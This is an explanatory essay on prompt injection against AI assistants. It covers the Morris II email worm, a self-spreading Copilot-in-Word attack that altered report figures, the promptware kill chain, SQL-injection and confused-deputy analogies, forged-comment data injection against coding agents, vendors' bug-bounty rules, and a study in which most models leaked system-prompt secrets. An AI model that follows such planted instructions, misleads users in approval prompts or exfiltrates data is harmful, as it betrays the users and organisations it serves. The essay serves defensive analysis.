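Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in March 2024 that an attack can spread from one person to another, using Morris II, a research worm for email assistants. As with EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email that the assistant may later retrieve from the victim's mailbox. The model then carries out the attacker's task, such as collecting private data, and copies the email's instructions into the outgoing message. The recipient's assistant can later retrieve those instructions from the recipient's mailbox, so the attack can keep spreading without another email from the attacker.

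### Copilot in Word

Måløy showed the same kind of spread through documents in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, which he disclosed on his blog En Klype Salt on 28 July 2026. An outsider shares a document that contains hidden instructions, and the victim uses it as a source when drafting or editing a report with Copilot in Word. In the demonstration, Copilot halved the report's financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into it. The report could then infect the next document that someone based on it, even after the original file was gone.

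The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account, and the victim doesn't always have to attach the file. iTnews reports that Copilot can find it while searching the victim's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, for relevant material. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out that the text spreads only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected document is in the context.

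That requirement determines how far such a worm could spread. Suppose people use each infected document in $n$ further Copilot drafts, and the model copies the instructions with probability $p$. Each infected document then produces $np$ new ones on average. With four drafts and a 50% chance of copying, that is two, and the number of infected documents grows. With a 20% chance, it is 0.8, and the outbreak eventually dies out. A successful demonstration shows that the model can copy the instructions and that a copy can infect another document, but it doesn't establish $n$, which depends on an office's habits, or $p$, which depends on the model.

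Måløy reported the attack on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. They agreed to wait 90 days before disclosure, then extended the period twice, to 144 days. Microsoft's first change, a new editing feature in early April, stopped the original wording, but Måløy got a different version through on the day he confirmed the fix. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot in Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later, he reproduced the attack, including its spread, on the even newer GPT-5.6. The attack still worked when he published, so he described it in general terms and withheld the wording.

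Måløy argues that a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document is already influencing the judgement. He thinks adding a second model as a guard only moves the problem, because the guard can be fooled too. This is a good argument against relying on a model's judgement alone, but a guard can still help. If it can only approve or reject a document, fooling it doesn't alter any report, and the attacker still has to fool the main model with the same text.

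Defenders have another way to detect an attack that spreads, because the same instructions have to appear in both what the assistant reads and what it writes, and software can compare the two. Brodt and colleagues rate such detection as easy to add and harmless to ordinary use, though it needs regular updates as attackers vary the copies, and it works only after the first infection. Reports also legitimately quote their sources, so a crude comparison would raise false alarms.

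Until there is a robust fix, Måløy advises customers to distrust documents from outside and to check what Copilot produces. Microsoft's advice is similar. Checking may reveal wrong figures to someone who knows the right ones, but it is less likely to reveal hidden text. Distrusting outside documents helps only against the first infection, because the second victim receives a report that a colleague wrote with Copilot's help and has much less reason to suspect it.

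### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues think "prompt injection" is too narrow a name for attacks like these. They propose "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malware, and describe it with a kill chain. A kill chain is the series of stages an attacker goes through, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop the attack. The table shows their seven stages and the number of cases that reached each one, counted from their list of 36 incidents and studies between February 2023 and January 2026.

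| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes limits on what the model will do | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The planted prompt finds out what data and tools are available | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or in stored material | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions later | 2 |
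| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or people | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data | 36 |

According to the paper's abstract, at least 21 of the attacks pass through four or more stages. The list itself gives 22, and none of them passes through more than five. (The introduction says at least 15, which matches the number for 2025 and 2026 alone.)

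Reaching four stages is less demanding than it sounds, because nearly every case gets three of them for entering the context, influencing the model and achieving something. Brodt and colleagues define privilege escalation as jailbreaking, but for EchoLeak they count the way retrieval mixed an outsider's email with internal data, which is quite different. They also count an email that stays in a mailbox as persistence. EchoLeak therefore reaches four stages, though it neither spread nor gave the attacker lasting control.

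Brodt and colleagues also find that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026. Three cases are too few for a reliable baseline, and the later rise is only from 58% to 71%. The trend is evidence that products with memories and more tools allow longer attacks. It is weak evidence of what criminals do, because most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have an incentive to show as many stages as they can. Rehberger alone accounts for 12 of the 36 cases. Nassi, one of the paper's authors, contributed three, all of which reached five stages. Not every case came from a researcher. In November 2024, for example, someone won about $47,000 by tricking Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet.

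Malware is still a reasonable comparison for what these attacks can do, since SpAIware persisted after the victim left the web page and Morris II copied itself. The comparison is weaker on reliability. A malicious program normally runs the same way on every suitable computer, while a planted prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge. They offer their stages as an aid to thinking and don't claim that every attack fits them. *SoK*, a survey of October 2026, sorts injections by technique, such as giving the model a persona or setting a condition for later action. It leaves out reconnaissance and command and control because they concern the course of an attack.

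The malware comparison helps most in deciding what to do after an attack. Brodt and colleagues found many defences against the first two stages but only three kinds against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. A company that discovers an infected Word document also has to find the copies, as it would with a virus, because they keep working after the original is deleted. Måløy has proposed that documents written with an assistant carry a record of their sources and of the model's changes. According to Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, such a record wouldn't prevent an infection but would let the company trace its spread.

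## What kind of trust failure is this?

Security engineers have variously compared prompt injection to malware, to SQL injection, to programs that misuse their privileges on someone else's behalf, and to the tricks that con artists play on office staff. Each comparison suggests a different way to fix the problem.

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection gave prompt injection its name. Suppose a bank's website lets customers search their payments by sender, and a careless programmer builds the database command by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks:

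`SELECT * FROM payments WHERE sender = 'Smith'`

This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker causes the same mistake deliberately by typing a quotation mark followed by a command. The database runs that command because nothing in the finished line shows which words came from the programmer and which from the customer.

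A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command and the name separately. The programmer writes a question mark where the name will go:

`SELECT * FROM payments WHERE sender = ?`

The database parses this line, which means working out what the command does, without using the name. It then only compares the name with the senders on file. If $q$ is the programmer's line, and $d$ and $d'$ are any two things a customer might type, then

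$$\mathrm{command}(q,d)=\mathrm{command}(q,d')$$

The name can change which payments the search returns, but it can't turn the search into a deletion. This guarantee holds for any name, so the programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous ones.

An application can also keep its instructions and a document separate until they reach the model, as StruQ does with reserved separators. But the database's guarantee depends on how it treats the name after receiving it, and a language model can't treat a document that way. SQL's grammar determines what counts as a command, whereas in English "guests should confirm by Friday" may be information to one reader and a request to another. A database also doesn't need to understand the name, because it only has to compare characters. A model summarising a letter has to interpret every sentence, using the same mechanism it uses to interpret its instructions.

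*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the NCSC, and many of the security professionals he talks to know SQL injection well and assume that prompt injection is similar. He argues that a model only predicts the next token, and that detectors, training and markers all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) agree in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, where they list parameterisation as the architectural fix for SQL injection and "none known" for prompt injection.

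Escaping, an older and weaker fix for SQL injection, also works poorly with language models. Programmers used to escape a customer's quotation marks by adding a character that makes the database treat each mark as ordinary text. This can work because the database follows exact rules. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that language models sometimes treat an escaped mark as a real one, and even accept marks that any ordinary parser would reject. Such attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time across six models when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured records.

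The comparison with SQL injection is more useful as history. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites but most of those sites had not yet protected themselves. A decade of break-ins then led to safer defaults. He fears that products built on language models will go through the same sequence, possibly without a complete fix at the end.

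Maloyan and Namiot also compare a model's context with a computer's memory, which stores programs and data together and so allows some classic attacks. They conclude that the weakness is inherent in the architecture and that no patch can fix it. But computer makers did find a partial fix, and modern processors can block the execution of anything in memory marked as data. Running an instruction is a distinct event that the hardware can check, but nothing comparable happens inside a language model when it follows a sentence in its context. The closest equivalent is the model's request to use a tool, which ordinary software can check.

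### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

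Hardy's compiler did what the user asked and wasn't malicious. It failed because it had permissions from both the user and the system, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who may not write to the billing file has no such token to give the compiler. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs several public catalogues of security flaws, lists the confused deputy as CWE-441, which covers programs that pass on a request without preserving its source.

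An office assistant resembles Hardy's compiler in that an attacker can get it to use permissions the attacker lacks. Hardy's attacker gave the compiler its orders, but in EchoLeak the person giving Copilot orders was the victim, so checking whether that person could open the files would have found nothing wrong. Capabilities wouldn't prevent this attack on their own, because the assistant would already hold the victim's tokens when it read the attacker's email. They help only if each token covers no more than the current task.

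Recent papers define "confused deputy" differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where a user gets an agent to do something the user is not permitted to do, such as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it for an agent that injected content has turned against its purpose, and lists separately the case where injected content gets an agent to use more permissions than its task needs. Only the second definition covers EchoLeak. A vendor that promises protection against confused deputies may therefore only be checking users' permissions, which would not stop an attack sent in a stranger's email.

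*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats indirect injection as privilege escalation through a confused deputy. It concludes that an injection's severity depends on the authority the agent has at that moment, so the same sentence may be harmless to an assistant that only writes summaries and harmful to one that pays bills. It also concludes that filtering hostile text without limiting the agent's authority treats only the symptom, while limiting authority without tracking outsiders' influence addresses only part of the cause.

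### The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy"

David C thinks the confused deputy is a better model for prompt injection than SQL injection is. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, as they could have fixed Hardy's compiler, but a language model is, in his phrase, an "inherently confusable deputy", and some risk will remain whatever its developers do.

Most of his advice follows from that. Designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call, and limit the system's actions with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. The people responsible for the risk need to know that no product will remove it. Companies should log tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need practice and the failures may give an early warning. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the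 task without a language model.

He also recommends a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party has only that party's privileges. At bunq, the assistant would have had only a stranger's privileges after reading the stranger's payment note. That would have stopped the phishing message, but it would also have cut the assistant off from the rest of the account, which the customer had asked about. The rule is easy to apply to an assistant that sorts public enquiries, but much harder for one that reads a manager's mail all day.

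David C writes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, but a little later he makes the stronger claim that the risk can't be mitigated. The evidence on training supports only the weaker claim. Even the weaker claim means that most companies have to plan for a successful attack.

### Scope violation

After EchoLeak, Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation", which defines an attack by the boundary it crosses between untrusted text and trusted data. This suggests keeping outsiders' text and private data out of the same context, or controlling where the data can go when both are present.

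Taken literally, the definition covers too much. If a customer emails to ask for the current price list and an employee has Copilot draft a reply, an outsider's text has led the model to use internal data, but nobody has done anything wrong. An engineer needs some way to tell this from EchoLeak. Siu and colleagues propose "data isolation", a rule that data may move from a source to a destination only if that pair is on a list of permitted flows. Under this rule, a company could allow customers to receive price lists but not salary files. In their own example, a cooking assistant learns one user's grocery budget and mentions it to another user, which breaks the rule even though there is no attacker.

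The definition also misses attacks that steal no data. Sending the phishing message to bunq's customer didn't require private data to leave the bank, and a buyer who gets an agent to overstate a refund has no interest in the company's files. The term "scope violation" best describes data theft by injection, where it draws attention to the point at which data leaves the system.

### Social engineering of a machine

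OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as a kind of social engineering specific to conversational AI. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why. In the company's experience, the most effective real attacks have become less like blunt commands and more like ordinary business messages containing a plausible request. Outside researchers reported one such email in 2025, which worked on ChatGPT in half of their tests. OpenAI concludes that filtering incoming text for these attacks is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it.

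OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will lie to this worker, and some will make threats. The company doesn't expect its staff to see through every lie, so its payment system caps the refunds each customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to give an agent the same controls they would put on a human in its position. It combines this with an older method that looks for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. For example, if ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, software can show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer.

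The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with social engineering misleading, and there is evidence for that view. A con artist succeeds by being believed, but the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested worked even when its justifications were absurd. Their models had apparently mistaken who was speaking, not found the speaker convincing. If that is generally true, making models more sceptical of odd requests will help less than OpenAI's comparison suggests. The advice about refund limits still holds, since a cap works whatever caused the agent's mistake.

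### A failure of integrity

A more abstract definition covers all of these cases. In computer security, integrity means that only those with the right to change something can change it. Information-flow models, which researchers have used since the 1970s, give every input a level of integrity and forbid low-integrity inputs from influencing high-integrity results. For an assistant, let $h$ be the words of the developer and the user, let $l$ and $l'$ be any two texts that an outsider might supply, and let $a$ be the action the assistant takes. The rule is

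$$a(h,l)=a(h,l')$$

Strictly, each action should have the same probability on both sides of the equation, because a model chooses its words partly at random. The equation has the same form as the one for parameterised queries, which the database satisfies exactly because nothing a customer types can change the command.

An assistant would be useless if outside text couldn't influence anything it produced. The application puts a letter into the context so that the letter will influence the answer, a difficulty Microsoft also notes, and two different letters ought to produce two different summaries. The rule against outside influence therefore has to apply to only some of what the assistant does. A letter may determine what the summary says, but it shouldn't determine whether the assistant emails the summary, or to whom.

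Protecting the choice of tools isn't enough. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can carry out exactly the steps its user intended while an attacker supplies one of the values, such as the account number for a transfer. The attacker doesn't need to give an instruction. The refund cases that Zhang and colleagues built work this way. Somebody has to decide which sources may determine each value.

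Siu and colleagues try to express that decision with four conditions. The agent must pursue a task that the user authorised, each action must serve that task, instructions must come from authorised sources, and data must flow only where the permissions allow. They count a case as indirect injection if an unauthorised source led to an action and the action doesn't serve the user's task:

$$s\notin S_{\mathrm{auth}}\quad\text{and}\quad H(a)=0$$

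Here $S_{\mathrm{auth}}$ is the set of authorised sources, and $H(a)$ is 1 if the action serves the task and 0 if it doesn't. An instruction on a recipe website to bake something at 350°F doesn't come from an authorised source, but a cooking agent can legitimately obey it because the user asked the agent to follow the recipe. If a summarising agent finds an instruction in an email to send out all the customer data, the source isn't authorised and the action doesn't serve the task. Considering both the source and the task accounts for how the same kind of sentence can be welcome in one document and hostile in another.

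It handles values less well. In another example, the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards the agent should charge. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though buying the ingredients serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. But their formula for a secure action allows it. The formula requires that the action serve the task and, separately, that either the source be authorised or the action serve the task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the condition on sources never rules anything out. The example is a better guide than the formula, because an engineer would want to know whether a recipe page is authorised to specify the card, even when the purchase serves the task.

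All four conditions also depend on knowing which inputs caused an action. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

### Where the public catalogues put it

Companies often meet these ideas through standard catalogues, which group attacks for different purposes.

| Catalogue | What it collects | Entry | How it frames the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
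| OWASP list (2025) | Main risks in language-model applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection | First of ten risks, with excessive agency as a separate one |
| MITRE's CWE | Weaknesses in software | CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | An application builds a prompt from outside text without making that text harmless |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use on AI | AML.T0051, Prompt Injection | A step an attacker takes, whatever the underlying fault |
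| NIST's taxonomy (2025) | Attacks on machine learning | Indirect prompt injection | Grouped by the attacker's aim, such as breaking integrity or privacy |

CWE-1427 and MITRE's entry for SQL injection both use the phrase "improper neutralization". The phrase suggests that a developer could neutralise the text properly, an expectation David C warns against. His post links instead to CWE-441, the confused deputy.

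OWASP's list is probably the one most buyers know. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) still cited its 2025 edition in June 2026. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that the list's categories don't show where to put a defence. Two real incidents, a malicious add-on that secretly copied outgoing mail and an attack on GitHub Copilot through a project's files, both get the label LLM07, "Insecure Plugin Design". The first calls for checks on which add-ons a company installs, and the second for isolating what tools return. The criticism is fair, but the label comes from an earlier edition. In the 2025 list, LLM07 covers leaks of system prompts.

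Chu proposes sorting attacks by the part of the agent they target and by how long they take to do harm. Chu traces indirect injection and other attacks on tools to "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives the most trust to text from its surroundings, which should get the least. This restates the integrity rule and usefully adds a ranking. Only Chu categorized the survey's 116 papers, so another reader might have placed some of them differently.

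Maloyan and Namiot classify failures by which of four boundaries is broken. The user-agent boundary means that the user's instructions should outrank outside content, and the agent-tool boundary means that an agent should treat what a tool returns as data. The tool-tool boundary should prevent one tool from steering another, and the session boundary should prevent past sessions from endangering the present one. The scheme is useful for reviewing a design. Miggo's attack on Gemini crossed the tool-tool boundary when text from one calendar event led to the creation of another, and CoSnitch crossed the session boundary when a web page planted a memory. The first two boundaries are hard to tell apart in practice, since a tool result that overrides the user breaks both. The session boundary is also difficult to apply because memories are meant to influence later conversations.

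Maloyan and Namiot report that 73% of tested platforms fail to adequately enforce at least one boundary. They don't explain the figure, and it can't refer to the five platforms they rate, since three out of five is 60% and four is 80%. They also ran no replication experiments, so the figure is weak evidence.

### Attacks without a planted instruction

Two attacks from the summer of 2026 test these definitions because neither involved an agent following something it had identified as a stranger's order.

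Choi and colleagues demonstrated the first kind on Claude Code and two other coding agents. A developer asks the agent to fix an error by applying the solution that the project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. An attacker posts a comment that imitates the format in which the agent receives such discussions, so part of the comment looks like a separate one from the maintainer. The agent then follows the developer's request but applies the attacker's solution.

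Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection and still count it as a form of indirect prompt injection. They describe the difference with a simple piece of notation. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the data an agent can trust (such as the name of a comment's author) and $D_U$ the data it can't (such as the comment's text). The attacker adds $D_A$ to the untrusted data. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves almost as if $D_A$ were part of the instructions:

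$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\,D_U\|D_A)\big)\approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I\|D_A,(D_T,\,D_U)\big)$$

In a data injection, it behaves almost as if $D_A$ were part of the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\,D_U\|D_A)\big)\approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T\|D_A,\,D_U)\big)$$

Separating instructions from data doesn't address data injection, because the boundary that fails is between different parts of the data. In tests against the strongest agent defences, ordinary injections succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, while data injections succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Asking the user for approval didn't help much, since the agent told the user that the maintainer had recommended the fix. A related attack on web agents failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas labelled the parts of a page with random codes that an attacker couldn't predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic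 have acknowledged the reports.

The other attack is Rehberger's on Claude Code, in which the agent ran a file from an attacker's archive. Rehberger claims it worked 80% of the time. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) stopped calling it "prompt injection" after a reader corrected him. He renamed it a "confused environment attack", which implies that the fault lay in the agent's surroundings.

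| Description of the failure | EchoLeak's email | Forged maintainer's comment | Attacker's archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that the model treats as an instruction | Yes | No | No |
| Confused deputy, in the broad sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope violation | Yes | No | Only if the program goes on to use private data |
| Social engineering | Yes, a plausible business email | Yes, an impersonation | Yes, a lure |
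| Low-integrity input that decides a high-integrity action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The confused deputy and the integrity rule cover all three attacks, but only because they leave out most of how each one worked. An engineer who knows only that an outsider influenced a privileged action doesn't yet know whether to change the model's training, the labels on its data or the machine that runs its code. The narrower descriptions make it clearer what to change, but they leave some cases uncovered.

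Those gaps can affect what a test measures. In July, Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 indirect-injection scenarios on Claude Code. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, a feature that checks the agent's actions automatically. Rehberger's result doesn't contradict that figure if his attack wasn't an injection, though the distinction matters little to a customer whose computer has run an attacker's program.

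Some cases may meet one definition of prompt injection but not another. Early in August, Willison had imagined a software package whose documentation tells readers to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package is malicious. He wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this. The attack fits his description of prompt injection because someone has planted the instruction in the documentation. But a user who asks an agent to run the tests presumably wants it to follow the documentation, and fetching the files appears to serve that request, so the attack may not be an injection by the definition Siu and colleagues use.

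### Which differences matter to an engineer

David C, OpenAI and Rehberger describe these attacks differently but give much the same advice, which is to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage with controls outside the model. Rehberger would run unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, and keep passwords and cloud credentials where the agent can't reach them. These measures work whether the agent obeyed a stranger, believed a forged comment or ran the wrong file, so an engineer can adopt them without first deciding what to call the attack.

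The definitions matter more when an engineer has to write a specific check. A check on the user's permissions stops an employee who asks for everyone's salary, but it doesn't stop EchoLeak. Stopping EchoLeak requires checking who wrote the text that led to the request, or where the data is going. A check for planted instructions misses the forged comment and the inflated refund. To catch those, the software has to track where an author's name or a sum of money came from, and check whether that source is authorized to supply it.

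How a company classifies prompt injection also affects when it considers the work finished. A team that treats it as a kind of SQL injection will expect a patch to fix the problem permanently, as a parameterised query would. If David C is right, each patch blocks one route of attack, and the company should keep a record of the remaining risk and reassess it whenever the assistant gains a new tool.

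## When do vendors treat an injection as a vulnerability?

A researcher who gets an assistant to follow a planted instruction usually reports it to the company that makes the assistant. The company decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, meaning a security flaw it should fix, and whether to pay for it. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish rules for such reports, mostly as part of bug bounties, programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws. None of the four accepts strange output alone, but they differ on which harms count, how reliably an attack must work, and what the user should have prevented.

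### The published rules

Microsoft writes that prompt injection is "not necessarily a vulnerability". The company counts an injection as one if the attack has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend, but not if it only influences the model's answer.

Microsoft rates the severity of reported flaws in AI systems using a table it calls a bug bar. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to act first, such as by clicking a link. By these definitions, EchoLeak would be Critical and Reprompt would be Important. The ratings are guidelines, and Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

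The bug bar also lists injections that only influence what the model writes, but assigns them no severity. The phishing message in bunq's app would fall into this category if Microsoft had made the app, because the attacker took no data and the assistant only answered. A poisoned document without instructions fits this category even less well, since Microsoft defines prompt injection as injecting instructions. Microsoft lists false or misleading content separately, among content problems that it marks only as in or out of scope for investigation.

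Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's current programme, which offers rewards specifically for flaws in its AI products, on 6 October 2025 in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, or that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. It also pays for lasting manipulation of a victim's "AI environment", which seems to include planted memories. The largest reward SecurityWeek lists is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini or Search. Data theft from the same products earns up to $15,000.

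Google's AI bounty program excludes direct prompt injections but accepts some indirect ones. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, but Google's own examples of qualifying bugs include indirect injections. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions two, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends an attacker a summary of the victim's email.

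Google used to distinguish more sharply between vulnerabilities and "abuse risks". Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe a vulnerability as a loophole that requires a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature and calls for protections around it. Indirect injection resembles an abuse risk because it exploits a useful feature, but it can have the same results as an ordinary break-in. Under the new programme, a single panel reviews both kinds of report and pays whichever reward is higher, so researchers no longer lose money because of how a report is classified.

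OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, alongside its existing bounty for security flaws. The new programme accepts reports of real risks that don't meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability, so a reward doesn't imply that OpenAI considers the injection a vulnerability. The programme covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent into doing something harmful or leaking sensitive information. The hijacking has to work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds.

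Anthropic's rules are the hardest to apply to prompt injection because they don't mention it. Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme to new reports on 7 May and sent researchers to its bug bounty. The bounty policy, dated the same day, covers flaws in "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with model content and responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. It requires reproducible steps but sets no minimum success rate.

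An indirect injection involves both the model's response and the code that acts on it. If a planted instruction gets Claude to call a tool, one reader could blame the response, which the policy doesn't cover, and another could blame the software that allowed the call. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it refers technical vulnerabilities back to the company's security channels.

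Anthropic does fix some flaws of this kind, including one in Claude Desktop that it repaired in version 1.1.2321. Information Security Buzz reports that clicking a link submitted an attacker's prompt without showing the user all of it, much as in Reprompt. The application clearly mishandled links, so this flaw is easier to classify as a vulnerability than a case where Claude follows instructions in a document it reads.

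### One finding under four sets of rules

Suppose a researcher shares a document containing a planted instruction. When the victim asks an office assistant to summarise the document, the assistant sends the victim's private meeting notes to an outside address. The victim does nothing else, and the attack works in 30 of 100 attempts.

The table shows how each company would probably treat this finding and three variations on it under its own rules if it had made the assistant. Every company reserves some discretion.

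| Finding | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes leave without approval, 30% success | Critical, unless the low rate reduces it | Qualifies as data theft | Falls short of 50% | Unclear whether this is a flaw in code or a model response |
| The same, 60% success | Critical | Qualifies | Qualifies | Still unclear |
| The user has to approve the message, 60% success | Important | Doubtful, since the user approved it | Probably qualifies if the agent misled the user | Probably the user's responsibility |
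| The assistant only writes a false summary, 60% success | No severity given | Probably excluded as a content problem | Only if the researcher shows plausible and material harm | Out of scope as a model response |

The original finding falls in Microsoft's highest class but below the threshold for OpenAI's safety bounty. OpenAI might still accept it, because the company can transfer a report to its security programme and considers some other findings case by case. But a researcher who read only the announcement could reasonably decide not to submit it.

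If an attack needs the user to approve an action with an extra click, Microsoft rates it as less severe but still treats it as a vulnerability. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them, and the third row is based on the assumption that it would apply the same principle here. That principle works only if the approval request is accurate, which it wasn't in Choi and colleagues' forged-comment attacks.

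Under every vendor's rules, an injection that falsifies a summary is the least likely to count as a vulnerability. A summary that leaves out a warning or changes a figure can cost a company more than a stolen email title, but the loss comes later, when somebody relies on it. Vendors also have trouble telling such a summary from an ordinary mistake by the model. Researchers therefore have the least reason to report these attacks, even though users are also the least likely to notice them.

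Rules written for conventional software, where separate flaws usually have separate causes, are also hard to apply to injections. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and Google (2023) excluded problems it already knew about. Every injection has the same cause at some level, because a model can't reliably separate instructions from data. A vendor that applied such a rule strictly could therefore reject almost any new injection as a known problem. Google's examples of qualifying attacks suggest that it doesn't apply its rule that strictly.

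### Secrets in the system prompt

Microsoft doesn't count extraction of a system prompt as a vulnerability. Extracting another user's confidential input, by contrast, is Important.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, November 2026) tested how easily models reveal the contents of their system prompts. The study covered 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code.

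The code leaked from 296 models, or 82%, at least once. Of the other 67, 50 were still awaiting a result and the researchers had discarded 17, so they had not necessarily resisted. Counting a single leak as a failure is a harsh standard for a model, but it suits a password, which an attacker needs to read only once.

The advice from Zoppi Serpa and colleagues supports Microsoft's rule, even though eight out of ten models had the weakness. They tell developers not to store secrets in system prompts, and they cite OWASP, whose 2025 list warns against treating the prompt as secret or using it as a security control. If a developer puts a database password in the prompt, the mistake is the developer's, and the fix is to move the password. A promise from the model's maker to keep prompts secret would encourage developers to rely on a protection that fails easily.

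Some vendors have taken such leaks more seriously. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found 31 of 36 commercial AI applications vulnerable to attacks that included prompt theft. Ten vendors confirmed the vulnerabilities. A small company whose product is largely a prompt has more to lose than Microsoft does if that prompt leaks.

The code in the study was meaningless, which limits any comparison with the bug bar, and the researchers don't claim that models would give up sensitive information as readily. Each success does show that the model followed a user's request over the developer's explicit instruction. Microsoft's rule makes that failure unimportant only if nothing else in the product depends on the instruction. A developer who has told an assistant never to discuss one customer's account with another still needs ordinary software to enforce that restriction.

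### When the user has agreed to trust a folder

In October 2026 a dispute over coding tools tested how far a user's consent relieves the vendor of responsibility. The security company Forever Security had examined the built-in browsers that developers use to preview their work in five of these tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that in OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, one click on a link could expose files from elsewhere on the developer's computer. The fault was mostly in the browser, but the assistant offered the developer the link, which made it look safe. In Cursor, a fourth tool, a web page could also plant a command for the agent.

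Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports and cited Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. On this view, a developer who says yes has agreed to run what the folder contains and should expect the consequences. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that the tools are unusable unless developers agree, so everyone does, and the prompt offers "zero protection".

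Weizman probably overstates his case, since a prompt may still stop some people from opening a stranger's project. But the vendors' argument also has a weakness. VS Code and Claude Desktop both had a limit meant to confine a page to its project folder, and the attack got past it. That limit would have had no purpose if trusting a folder meant giving it access to the whole disk. A developer can reasonably trust a project with its own files without trusting it with passwords stored elsewhere.

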